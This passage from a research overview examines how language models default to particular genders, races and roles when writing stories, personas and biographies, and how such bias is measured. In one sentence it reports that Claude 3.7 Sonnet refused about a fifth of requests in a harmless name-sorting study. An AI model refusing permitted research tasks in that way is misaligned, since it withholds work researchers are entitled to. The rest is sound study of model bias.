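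Both sides accept that output is concentrated, which is what matters to a user. The problem persists in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, including some from 2026 such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 80.5% of the metaphors used a river. Across their twelve topics, the average similarity between responses from the same model was still about 0.8.

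Neither paper shows that people would do any better. "Time is a river" is an ancient comparison, and a crowd of human writers might choose it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but set the results aside because they suspected that most of the submissions came from chatbots. The work by Zhang and colleagues is more useful for comparing output with something like training data. They counted mentions of US states in RedPajama, a public collection of text for training language models. Direct requests to name a state kept producing the same few, such as California and Texas, and the answers were much more concentrated than the mentions in the text.

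### Does it help to reason first?

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which could in principle let them correct a default. In *When AI Hesitates*, the psychologist Calvin Lai (2026) explains his study with Messi Lee, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted in July 2026, according to Lai's Diversity Science Lab. Their method adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can and usually take longer when the sorting rule goes against a common association.

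In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, the preprint of that study, Lee and Lai (2025) counted reasoning tokens instead of measuring time, as the human test does. They told a model to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", gave it a name such as Steve, and recorded how many tokens it used before answering. Then they reversed the rule. OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern in most of the ten tests.

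Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly did the reverse on race and gender, using more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. It often discussed bias in its reasoning and refused about a fifth of all requests. Lee and Lai think safety training is the likely cause, although the model's discussion of bias did not explain its token counts.

The rule in each prompt fixed the correct answer, so the study measures how much reasoning a model produces but doesn't show whether reasoning changes what it says. A model may need extra tokens to put Steve under "family" and still put him there every time. The effect also appeared when the models had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so it isn't specific to social groups.

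In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave models a list of words, such as "salary" and "wedding", and had them attach one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, to each. A score of 1 means that every choice followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall lean. Across fifteen stereotypes, the average score fell from 0.488 without reasoning to 0.299 with it.

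Nearly all of that drop came from two of the four model families. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.589 to 0.181 when Apsel and Jones switched its reasoning on, which is the cleanest comparison because the model stayed the same. OpenAI's drop from 0.413 to 0.130 is harder to interpret because they compared GPT-4.1 with a different model, o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, and neither did Llama 3.3 when told to think step by step.

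Reasoning also did not reduce the scores for words without a social meaning, such as "cause", which tends to appear near words for bad things. If reasoning weakened word associations in general, those scores should have fallen too. The improvement seems to depend on the model treating the task as one about stereotypes, and a request for a short love story about a nurse does little to prompt that.

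Results from medicine are less encouraging. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models bias tests for clinical settings and found that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce bias. Reasoning models have also written stereotyped patient cases.

Reasoning did little in Jang and colleagues' experiments when the only goal was variety. Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4o's average distance from its targets from 0.52 to 0.43. Giving it an explicit sampling procedure reduced the distance only to 0.48, because the model has to supply the random number itself. For example, if the rule is to pick a number from 1 to 100 and answer A for anything up to 70, a model that nearly always picks 42 will nearly always answer A, instead of 70% of the time.

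## How is the bias measured, and against what?

Anyone who says that a model writes too few male nurses must first decide how many would be enough. Researchers usually compare output with official statistics on who does which job, because those are public and most training data is not. But the share of men in the nursing workforce doesn't determine what share of fictional nurses should be men.

### Match, exaggerate or balance

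In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) compared Google's top 100 images for each of 45 occupations with US labour statistics. They described three standards that a search engine could adopt. It could match the actual shares of men and women in each occupation, exaggerate the majority, or bring the two groups closer to equal numbers.

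Matching real workforce shares is the easiest standard to defend. It gives people an accurate idea of who does a job, and Kay and colleagues expected it to make results seem only slightly worse to users. But those shares are partly a product of past discrimination. *Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audits personas from four language models across 41 US occupations. It uses official figures as a description, not a goal, because matching them can make existing inequalities look natural.

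The case for exaggeration is that users seem to like it. When Kay and colleagues asked people to pick one of eight images for a business presentation, people tended to choose the gender that dominates the occupation, even after the researchers adjusted for how professional or attractive each image looked. People also gave better ratings to sets of images that fitted the stereotype. But exaggeration gives a false picture of the profession, which may put people off jobs they could do. A developer who tunes a system on user ratings could end up with this standard by accident, much as in Zhang and colleagues' account of typicality bias, though few would choose it openly. Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026) point out in *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* that designers of interactive stories also sometimes use a stereotype on purpose, in order to subvert it.

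Balancing makes sense if pictures and stories influence what people think is normal. Equal numbers might weaken the idea that a job belongs to one gender, and Kay and colleagues suggest that users who at first find such results odd might get used to them. But anyone who takes the output as evidence about the profession will be misled. What counts as equal also depends on how the groups are defined. With four racial categories, each gets 25%, but splitting one in two cuts every share to 20%.

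Kay and colleagues didn't choose between matching and balancing. Munson said in the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015) that designers might reach different conclusions, but he would feel better if they chose consciously. The best choice probably depends on the use, so an audit needs to state which standard it applies. Matching suits a set of characters that stands in for a real population, like the 200 nurses for a training course, while balancing suits a careers poster for a school.

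### Six measures on one small table

Suppose a model writes 100 stories about nurses and 100 about engineers, each with one main character. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Women in the stories | Men in the stories | Women in the profession | Men in the profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 98 | 2 | 90% | 10% |
| Engineers | 10 | 90 | 20% | 80% |

Five common measures give these results, with the value for the real professions in brackets where it helps:

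| Measure | Nurses | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point gap for the minority | −8 | −10 |
| Representation ratio for the minority | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Top-category share | 98% (90%) | 90% (80%) |
| Shannon entropy | 0.14 (0.47) | 0.47 (0.72) |
| Lift for the majority | 1.81 (1.64) | 1.96 (1.78) |

The **percentage-point gap** is a group's share of the generated content minus its real share. It is easy to read, but a fall from 10% to 2% gives the same gap as a fall from 50% to 42%, even though the first leaves the group almost absent.

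The **representation ratio**, which Shieh and colleagues use, divides a group's generated share by its real one. Male nurses appear at one fifth of their real share and female engineers at half, so the ratio is worse for the nurses, although the gap between the two shares is larger for the engineers. The ratio is unstable for very small groups. If a group makes up 0.1% of a profession, a sample of 100 stories gives a ratio of 0 if the group never appears and at least 10 if it does.

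The **top-category share** is the share of the most common group. **Shannon entropy** measures how evenly the output is spread over all the groups:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is each group's share. With two groups, H is 0 if the model always writes the same one and 1 if it writes both equally often. Van der Linden and colleagues use these measures to separate models that nearly always give an occupation the same gender from models that vary but get the proportions wrong. Like the collision ratio, neither measure shows which group is on top.

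**Lift** measures how much more common a trait is in one group than in the output as a whole:

lift = P(b given a) / P(b)

Women are 98% of the nurses and 54% of all 200 characters, so the lift is 0.98/0.54, or 1.81. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne et al., 2026) uses lift to find stereotypes in stories from 23 models, and keeps only statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2. But lift cannot exceed 1/P(b), so a trait that more than half of all characters share cannot reach 2. The threshold works for rarer traits but would miss the nurses in this table. Lift also compares the model's output only with itself. In the real professions, the lift for women in nursing is 1.64, so a high value doesn't by itself show that the model has exaggerated anything.

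The sixth measure is a **regression** across occupations. It separates a uniform shift, where a model writes too many women in every job, from exaggeration, where it pushes each job further towards its existing majority. A simple version is

log-odds(generated share of women) = a + b × log-odds(real share of women)

where the log-odds of a share p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The nurses give 3.89 = a + 2.20b, and the engineers give −2.20 = a − 1.39b. Subtracting one equation from the other gives b = 1.70, and then a = 0.16. A slope b above 1 means exaggeration. The intercept a gives the shift: in an occupation that is half women, where the log-odds are 0, this model would write about 54% women. The average of the two gaps for women, +8 and −10, would have suggested a slight lean towards men.

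The separation is not entirely clean, because the shift depends on where along the line someone measures it. For an occupation with 36% women, the same equation predicts about 31%, so the shift is now away from women instead of towards them. Kay and colleagues measured the shift at 50% and found that such an occupation would have about 45% women in its images. Their evidence for exaggeration was weaker, with a p-value of 0.06. Van der Linden and colleagues measured the shift at their median occupation, which has about 36% women. Both studies fit a slightly different curve from the one above, but the same problem applies, so their shifts are not directly comparable.

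A slope below 1 can also be mistaken for a weaker stereotype. Van der Linden and colleagues found a slope below 1 for Black workers because the models wrote hardly any Black workers in most occupations.

Two points always fit a line perfectly, so a real audit needs dozens of occupations. Even then, it can overstate its certainty. For women in GPT-4's personas, van der Linden and colleagues' ordinary regression gives an intercept of −0.137 with a standard error of 0.226. At the median occupation, where the real share of women is 36%, that is consistent with GPT-4's personas being anywhere from 36% to 58% women. Their preferred method gives almost the same intercept, −0.132, but a standard error of only 0.006. That method probably counts thousands of near-identical personas as separate evidence, although the study has only 41 occupations.

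All six measures count people but don't assess how the output portrays them. Kay and colleagues found that many images of female construction workers were sexualized caricatures of women who almost certainly didn't work in construction. Because these images still count as images of women, adding more of them would improve every score in the table.

### How many stories it takes

One story about a female nurse is not evidence of bias, and several in a row may be chance. If a model made nurses male 13% of the time, the share in US nursing, a set of ten stories would still feature only women about a quarter of the time. The chance falls below 5% for 22 stories and is about 3 in 10⁶¹ for 1,000.

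Le Jeune and colleagues criticize earlier tests of open-ended writing for mostly scoring outputs one at a time. Those tests look for openly harmful passages, which current models rarely write.

The number of samples also limits what an audit can claim. If none of 1,000 stories includes a man, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. With 30 stories per occupation, an estimate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The samples must also be independent. Van der Linden and colleagues sent every request in a fresh conversation, because earlier personas in the context might lead the model to vary the next one.

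### Recognizing a stereotype and writing one

Developers often report results from a much simpler test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. For example, a model might read about a girl and a boy and have to answer which of them is bad at maths. When the text gives no clue, the right answer is that there isn't enough information.

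Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, scores 99.7% on the bias benchmark BBQ, according to Le Jeune and colleagues. They also had Opus and 22 other recent models write stories. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and left the rest to the model. Every model, including Opus, produced some associations that a panel of human raters considered harmful stereotypes.

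These results are compatible because the tasks are different. BBQ makes the possible stereotype obvious and lists "not enough information" as an answer, while a request for a story about a nurse does neither. A model could answer every BBQ question correctly and still name the nurse Sarah every time. A near-perfect score mainly shows that BBQ can no longer distinguish between the best models.

### Do short tests predict longer writing?

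*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a short test can stand in for realistic use. The short test gives a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "nurse is", and compares the probability that the next word is male ("he", "his", "boy") with the probability that it is female. It covers 20 occupations held mostly by women and 20 held mostly by men, and produces three scores.

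Neutrality is the average distance between the male and female shares, ignoring direction. In the invented table it is (0.96 + 0.80)/2 = 0.88. A model that matched the real professions exactly would score 0.70, and only perfect balance scores 0, so this measure implicitly assumes the balanced standard. Skew keeps the direction by averaging the male share minus the female share. For the table it is (−0.96 + 0.80)/2 = −0.08, which looks almost unbiased because the two stereotypes cancel out. The stereotype score is the share of output that fits the occupation's majority minus the share that doesn't, which is also 0.88.

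Lum and colleagues then calculated the same scores for three kinds of longer text: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a given job, personas of people using a product, and simple paragraphs for English learners. They generated at least 30 texts for each combination of model, task and occupation, and classified each by its pronouns. If the short test worked as a proxy for these longer tasks, it would rank the models in roughly the same order. A rank correlation of 1 would mean an identical order.

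| Rank correlation with the short test | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Someone who used the short test to choose the least biased model would have chosen wrong in all nine comparisons. Results on the longer tasks barely predicted each other either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write one-sided personas.

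The study covered nine models but could run the short test on only seven, because GPT-4 and Mixtral didn't provide the probabilities it needs. All seven are versions of Llama 2 or Flan-PaLM, which newer models have long since replaced. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed even a fairly strong relationship. The results are a good reason not to rely on the short test, but they don't prove that it is useless. Lum and colleagues advise a teacher who worries about gender in generated exercises to test the exercises she plans to use. They don't offer their own tasks as a general replacement for the short test.

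### What a name can show

Stories rarely specify a character's race, so researchers often infer it from the name. Shieh and colleagues used Florida voter records, in which 27 million people report their own race, to calculate the racial breakdown of people with each first name. Sarah counts as 74.9% White and Priya as 68.2% Asian.

This is fairer than assigning every Sarah to one group, but it pulls extreme results towards the middle. If a model wrote a thousand characters called Priya, the method would count 682 of them as Asian. It would count 251 of a thousand Sarahs as not White, even if the model never described any of them that way.

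The method works worst for groups whose names are also common in other groups. No name in the stories was more than 10% likely to belong to a Native American person. Shieh and colleagues take this as a sign that the stories leave Native Americans out, but a Navajo character called John would count as 88% White. They also searched the stories for explicit mentions of Native nations and found very few, which is better evidence. The voter records have no separate categories for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, so Shieh and colleagues based their estimates for those groups on the names of people on Wikipedia.

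Van der Linden and colleagues avoided guesswork by having models fill in a form with fields for gender and ethnicity. This makes the labels clear, but a model may fill in a form differently from how it writes a story.

### People the statistics leave out

US labour statistics record only men and women, so an audit that relies on them has no benchmark for nonbinary people. The tables that van der Linden and colleagues used also don't break occupations down by race and gender together, so they provide no benchmark for Black women, for example. Small groups are hard to count even when a benchmark exists. If a tool wrongly labels 1% of male and female characters as nonbinary, it will report 1% nonbinary characters for a model that never writes any.

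Bias against multiracial people is harder to measure. Van der Linden and colleagues let models give a persona several racial labels, and the models did so less than 1% of the time. The labour statistics seemed to imply that about 33% of cooks have more than one label. In their main text, Van der Linden and colleagues call this difference a near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity. That is too strong, as they largely concede in an appendix, because the statistics treat Hispanic as an ethnicity that overlaps with race. Most of the people with two labels are Hispanic workers who also gave a race.

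The overlap also affects the other results. If 70% of workers in an occupation were White and not Hispanic, and the other 30% were Hispanic and also described themselves as White, the statistics would show 100% White and 30% Hispanic. A model that wrote 70 White personas and 30 Hispanic ones would seem to underrepresent White people by 30 points, even though it had described the workforce quite well. Some of the 31-point shortfall of White workers in the audit probably comes from this difference in labelling.

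### Who does the judging

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of stories, so researchers use language models to label them. Rios-Sialer's three judges disagreed even about whether a character was a man, and deciding whether a text is harmful is much harder.

Le Jeune and colleagues asked their 23 models to rate how harmful 1,580 associations were, and compared the ratings with those of 247 people in the UK. The rank correlation was 0.62, which indicates moderate agreement. The models rated associations about gender as more harmful than people did, and those about age, religion, education and income as less harmful. Education and income were also among the subjects on which the models wrote the most harmful associations, so a model that checks its own stories is likely to miss many of the problems it creates. The human panel was about 90% White and came from one country, so it may not have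 recognized stereotypes familiar mainly to readers of Hindi or Arabic.

The choice of judge can change a model's bias score. Koenitz and colleagues built a public tool in which Claude Sonnet 5 rates generated narratives without being told which model wrote them. When they tried Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 as judges, both rated more leniently than Sonnet 5. The researchers checked the bias ratings with people who had lived experience of the settings in the stories. They also argue against a single verdict of "biased" or "unbiased", and their tool describes fairness, representation and sensitivity separately.

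### The same question in other words

Small changes in a prompt can alter the result as much as a change of model. Lum and colleagues reworded their short test and each of their longer tasks in ten ways, then ran them on the three Llama 2 models. Scores varied much more across versions of the short test than across versions of the longer tasks, possibly because a fragment like "nurse is" gives a model little context. Even when the researchers averaged the scores over all versions, the short test predicted results on the longer tasks poorly.

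Van der Linden and colleagues used one fixed prompt for more than 1.5 million personas. That makes the four models comparable, but it doesn't show what they would do if someone asked for "a typical engineer" or "a random engineer". Repeating the whole audit with other wordings is no longer possible because the providers have retired some of the models.

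## Who appears when the prompt names no group?

Most models give the people in an occupation the same gender nearly every time. It is usually the majority gender in the real job, but not always. In one very large test, four models all wrote mostly female chefs, although about three quarters of American chefs are men. Race varied more, but in some jobs almost everyone was of the same race.

That test is the persona audit by van der Linden and colleagues, who asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, in a one-line prompt, for a persona of someone in a given occupation in the United States. Two of the models come from American companies, one from a Chinese company and one from a French company, and newer versions have since replaced them all. Each persona had seven fields: name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. The researchers collected 10,000 personas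 per occupation from each model, except DeepSeek, which 	supplied 1,000 because of limits on its service. They report a total of 1.5 million, but these figures give about 1.27 million over 41 occupations. Either total is large enough to show the patterns below.

### One gender per job

The table gives the share of personas with the most common gender, and the share in the most common racial or ethnic group, for each model's median occupation.

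| Model | Most common gender | Most common racial or ethnic group |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% |

In a typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every persona the same gender. Gemini varied more, but more than 90% of its personas had the same gender in 20 of the 41 occupations, compared with 31 for GPT-4. The real occupations had an average gender entropy of 0.66, equivalent to an 83/17 split, while Mistral's average was 0.15, equivalent to a split of about 98/2.

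Stereotype exaggeration doesn't explain all of the results. The models usually gave an occupation the same majority gender as the real workforce, but in 27 of the 164 pairings of a model with an occupation, they reversed it. Twenty of those reversals were towards women. Women are 23% of chefs in the official statistics but made up between 59% and 100% of the chefs in the four models' personas. Three models also wrote mostly female chemists and doctors. The doctors are a weak example, since 46% of real doctors are women and a small increase is enough to produce a female majority. Gemini provides stronger examples. Women were 78% of its engineers, against 15% in the workforce, and 85% of its software developers, against 20%.

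Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that developers tuned the models for diversity and overshot. For Gemini, they cite a 2024 Google post about the company's image generator, not the text model they tested. Tuning may well be part of the cause, but other causes are possible, since Gadhia and colleagues found a similar lean towards women in OLMo 3 before any post-training.

A reversal also adds no variety. If a model makes every chef a woman instead of a man, a male chef who wants a character like himself is worse off than before. Someone who values representation for its role models might still welcome the female engineers. But among male-dominated jobs, the models overstated the share of men most in manual ones, such as truck driver, electrician and construction worker, so a girl who wants to be an electrician gets no such encouragement.

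The results are much less clear for women's overall share than for particular jobs. Averaged over occupations, women were slightly overrepresented. In the study's preferred regression, at the median occupation, where 36% of real workers are women, GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek overrepresent women by an estimated 7 to 11 percentage points, while Gemini underrepresents them by nearly 8. For the four models together, the estimated share of women is 6 points too low, although three of the four overrepresent women individually. Gemini's shortfall also depends on the method, because the ordinary regression puts its share of women about 1 point above the real one.

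Gender made almost no difference to pay in the personas. In the official statistics, the median gap across the occupations that allow a comparison is $7,592 a year in men's favour. In three of the four models it was zero, and in Gemini it was $750. The comparison covers only 11 to 24 occupations per model, because a gap can't be measured when a model gives everyone in a job the same gender. A company that used such personas to plan a product about salaries would be working with a population that has almost no gender pay gap.

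### Which racial groups gain and lose

Across all occupations and models, White workers were underrepresented by an average of 31 percentage points relative to their share in the labour statistics, and Black workers by 9 points. Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12.

These four numbers should add up to roughly zero, since a persona who isn't White has to be something else. They add up to −11, probably because the labour statistics count White Hispanic workers twice and the personas rarely had two labels. If that explains the whole difference, the White shortfall is closer to 20 points than 31, which is still large.

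A 9-point loss is more serious for Black workers because they start from a much lower share. In an occupation where about 11% of real workers are Black, the study's fitted curves predict about 2% or less in every model, with all three regression methods. In GPT-4, the exceptions were a few stereotyped jobs such as security guard and bus driver.

The average for Asian workers is misleading in another way. Much of it comes from extreme cases, such as biologists in Mistral's personas (87 points above the real share) and librarians in DeepSeek's (82 points). In the preferred regression, three of the four models slightly underrepresent Asian workers at the median occupation. An Asian user could therefore find many scientists who share her background but nobody who does in an ordinary job.

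A model can score well on overall diversity and still depict nearly everyone in some jobs as the same ethnicity. Gemini's racial entropy averaged 1.26, almost the same as the 1.32 in the real workforce, while the other three models were between 0.62 and 0.83. But 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96.0% of its cooks were Hispanic. About half of real housekeepers are Hispanic, and all four models overstated that share by about 48 points. A hotel that asked any of these models for profiles of housekeepers would get almost all Hispanic people, and switching to another of the four wouldn't help.

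Van der Linden and colleagues take the agreement between models from three countries as a sign of a shared cause, probably the web text they all learned from. This is plausible, but the models also all received the same prompt, and the researchers accept that a shared sensitivity to its wording could produce some of the agreement.

### When a model can leave gender out

The persona form forced each model to choose a gender. Models can and do leave gender out of a story. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six models the start of a story in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three more sentences. They collected 50 stories for each combination of seven animals, four destinations (a farm, a kitchen, a river and a store) and two or three temperatures per model, for a total of 23,800. They then used software to find the pronouns that referred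 to the animal.

The animal was called "it" or had no pronoun in 57% of the stories, was male in 41%, and was female in 2%. The last column below gives the female share of stories with a male or female animal.

| | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
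| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People (river only) | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

More than half of the 513 female animals were cats. Eight of the 3,400 bears were female. These counts may be too high, because in a hand check of 200 stories, a fifth of those the software had labelled female were not female.

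Neutral wording and a near absence of female characters can coexist because they come from two separate choices:

female share = (share of stories with a gendered animal) × (female share of those animals)

Calling more animals "it" reduces the share that have a gender but doesn't raise the share of gendered animals that are female. In GPT-4o's stories, 43% of the animals had a gender and 7% of those were female, so about 3% of all the animals were female. A parent who reads a few of these stories sees many bears without a gender and some male ones, and might reasonably conclude that the model is being careful. An auditor who counted only male characters could conclude the same, since 41% of characters in the models' stories were male, almost the same as the 40% in stories by people.

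The human figures come from an earlier survey, in which 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, completed almost the same line. The readers are not a representative sample, and they wrote three male animals for every female one, which is hardly an ideal. But their answers give some idea of what neutral wording replaces. Everyone in the survey wrote about a river, so the comparison is with the models' river stories, in which 65.6% of the animals were neutral, 31.6% male and 2.8% female. The models wrote a fifth fewer male animals than the readers did, and four fifths fewer female ones. If neutral wording had replaced male and female animals in equal proportion, nearly 9% of the river stories would still have had a female animal.

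Finkley and colleagues conclude that neutrality can itself erase women, and the evidence fits for some animals. People made cats female more often than any other animal, but the models made cats neutral in 89% of the river stories, against 53% for people. The case is weaker across models. OLMo 3 was the most neutral of the six and came closest to the human ratio of female to male animals, while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had one of the worst ratios. Six models are too few to show a firm pattern, but on these figures neutral wording seems more to hide a male default than to create one. Making OLMo 3 less neutral might well produce more female animals, but making GPT-5.1 less neutral would mainly produce more male ones.

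It is also unclear whether anyone intended the neutrality. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, hypothesizes that developers use it to avoid bias when gender is unclear. But "it" is also the ordinary English pronoun for an animal, and nearly half of the people in the survey avoided gender too. Of the two OpenAI models, the newer was neutral in 33% of its stories and the older in 57%, which doesn't suggest a growing effort to be neutral. The gap does suggest that some difference in how OpenAI trained the two models matters, but it doesn't identify that difference.

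The prompt didn't mention children, although its fairy-tale style suggests a children's story. Published children's books have a similar bias toward male animals. UW News describes Walsh's earlier analysis of 300 popular ones, in which most of the common animals were usually male and a frog or a wolf was "he" more than 90% of the time. A model that had learned from such books would produce few female bears even before post-training, and sharpening in post-training could remove most of those.

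Temperature barely changed the results overall, and a domestic setting didn't bring in more female characters. They appeared in 1.8% of the kitchen stories and 2.8% of the river stories.

### "His", "her" and "their"

Neutral wording did no better in the nurse stories. In Rios-Sialer's altar scene, adding "his partner" raised the male score from 0.023 to 0.867. Claude 3.5 Haiku can evidently write male nurses once "his" is in the text, but it doesn't tend to choose that word itself.

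A little arithmetic shows how rarely it must do so. Stories that continue with "his partner" are only one source of male nurses, so

0.023 ≥ P("his partner") × 0.867

and the probability of "his partner" can be at most about 2.7%. This treats the judges' scores as shares of stories and ignores sampling error in sets of 201, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

Rios-Sialer also tested "their partner", which a person might write to avoid specifying a gender. The male score rose only to 0.035, and the female score was still 0.791. The score for a same-sex couple was 0.007, lower than the 0.033 without any pronoun, though with so few stories the difference is too small to mean much. Rios-Sialer thinks the model read "their" as referring to a couple rather than one person. If so, the model defaulted to a gender even though the prompt used a word that many people now choose to avoid assuming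 one.

One of the few "his partner" stories that still had a female nurse mentioned "her 6 AM shift" in its opening sentence. The nurse was again named Sarah, and a man called Marcus watched her sleep on the couch between shifts.

### Star students and struggling students

Every example so far is about who appears. In a story with two characters, who gets which role also matters, and a group that is missing from one kind of role can be very common in another.

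Shieh and colleagues showed this in the study that established large-scale open-ended testing. Between August and November 2023, they collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, all long since replaced. The prompts covered 50 everyday situations at school, at work and in relationships. Each situation had one version in which nobody had power over anyone else, such as a student excelling in science class, and another in which one character was in a stronger position, such as a star student mentoring a struggling one.

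In the first version, people from minority groups were often missing. Shieh and colleagues report that some groups appeared up to about a hundred times less often than their share of the US population would predict. The second version would look more diverse by a simple count of characters because the same groups did appear, but they were mostly in the less powerful role: the struggling student, the patient rather than the doctor, the defendant rather than the lawyer, or the friend who borrows money.

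The researchers measured this with a subordination ratio, which divides a group's appearances in the weaker role by its appearances in the stronger one. A ratio of 1 means the group gets both roles equally often. Some ratios ran into the thousands. For example, Claude 2.0 gave the name Juan to a struggling student 1,380 times and to a star student once.

Like the representation ratio, this one is unstable when a count is tiny. A second Juan among the stars would have halved it to 690. It can also be enormous even if the model has no particular association between a name and failure. If a model gives nearly every star student one of a few default names, any other name that appears will appear almost entirely among the strugglers. The raw count is better evidence here. Each model wrote 15,000 school stories with a star and a struggler, so Juan was the struggling student in about 9% of Claude's.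 No first name is anywhere near that common among American students, and a default name for the star can't explain why the struggling student was so often named Juan.

The group results need more caution than the count for a single name, because the researchers inferred race from first names, a method that has problems with small groups. *Nature Communications* published a version of the study in 2026 as *Intersectional biases in narratives produced by open-ended prompting of generative language models*.

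All of these prompts contained the word "American", which could have pushed anyone who seemed foreign into the weaker part. In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) searched the 500,000 stories for characters with a nationality other than American. They trained a model for the search, because matching country names also picks up phrases like "Mexican food" and names like "Michael Jordan". They found such characters in only 9,710 stories, or about 2%. Those from nationalities outside the dominant group were more than fifty times as likely to have the weaker part as the stronger one.

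Nguyen and colleagues then replaced "American" with each of 195 countries and had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, write 292,500 new stories, each with a stronger and a weaker character. They report that the bias was worse when the prompt mentioned America, but that a lean towards the United States remained when it didn't. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the models were only flattering an American user, but it is thin because just 172 of the new stories, about one in 1,700, included a character from a country other than the one in the prompt. Stories about a Canadian software developer mentoring a new colleague, for example, almost never said that the colleague came from another country.

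## How are people portrayed once their group is present?

A model can write about a group often and still describe its members in a narrow way. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations, without mentioning gender. The models wrote about more women than men, even in most of the jobs that men dominate in real life. But they described women and men in the same job differently. These are some of the words that distinguished software engineers of each gender:

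| Women | Men | Nonbinary people |
|---|---|---|
| resilience | analytical | empathy |
| bias | GitHub | activism |
| imposter, syndrome | startup | artistic |
| underserved | podcasts | outspoken |
| doctorate | cycling | stereotypes |

The men's words are largely about software and hobbies (GitHub is a site where programmers share code), while many of the women's words are about being a woman in software. Exceptions include "underprivileged" for men and "TensorFlow", a machine-learning tool, for women. Still, a woman who asks for a sample biography for a conference programme could easily get one about the barriers she has overcome, while a man could get one about what he builds.

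### From word counts to a bias score

The method builds on Marked Personas, which Cheng and colleagues developed in 2023. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe people from named groups, then looked for words that were much more common for a marked group than for an unmarked one. Rare words can differ a lot by chance, so the method divides each difference by its likely error:

z = (log-odds of the word in group A's text − log-odds in group B's text) / standard error

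Suppose "resilience" accounts for 40 of 10,000 words about women and 10 of 10,000 words about men. The log-odds differ by 1.39 and the standard error is about √(1/40 + 1/10) = 0.35, so z is about 3.9, above the usual cutoff of 1.96. If the counts were 4 and 1, the word would still be four times as common for women, but z would be only about 1.2. The full method also adds counts from a reference text to both sides, which shrinks the estimated difference towards zero for words with little evidence.

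Marked Personas needs a prompt that names the group, and most everyday prompts don't. Mickel and colleagues therefore developed an extension called GAS(P), which has five steps as they applied it to gender:

1. Generate text about each occupation with the gender named in the prompt, and more text without it.
2. Sort the second set by pronouns and titles such as "Ms." and "Mr.", and keep generating until there are at least 100 women and 100 men for each occupation and prompt. Skip occupations where either gender makes up less than 10% of the output.
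3. Find the words that distinguish women from men within each occupation, after filtering out common English words.
4. Test whether the unprompted women resemble the women the model writes on request, and likewise for men.
5. Read the words in context and compare them with stereotypes that social scientists have described.

The fourth step uses embeddings of single words. The distance from one word list, S, to another, T, is

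d(S, T) = the average distance from each word in S to its nearest word in T

and the bias score of a list is

score(S) = d(S, words for requested women) − d(S, words for requested men)

If the words for unprompted women are on average 0.3 from the first list and 0.5 from the second, their score is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. If a model described both genders the same way, their scores would be equal. In all three models, women scored lower than men by far more than chance would explain. The resemblance was stronger on average in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5, although GPT-4o-mini wrote about more women.

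Mickel and colleagues warn that better representation can spread stereotypes. Suppose 30% of the women in a model's biographies fit a stereotype. If women go from 40% to 60% of the biographies, stereotyped women go from 12% to 18% of the total, even though the model describes women the same way as before. The researchers see this as a reason to check more than the number of women, not as a reason to stop trying to reduce bias.

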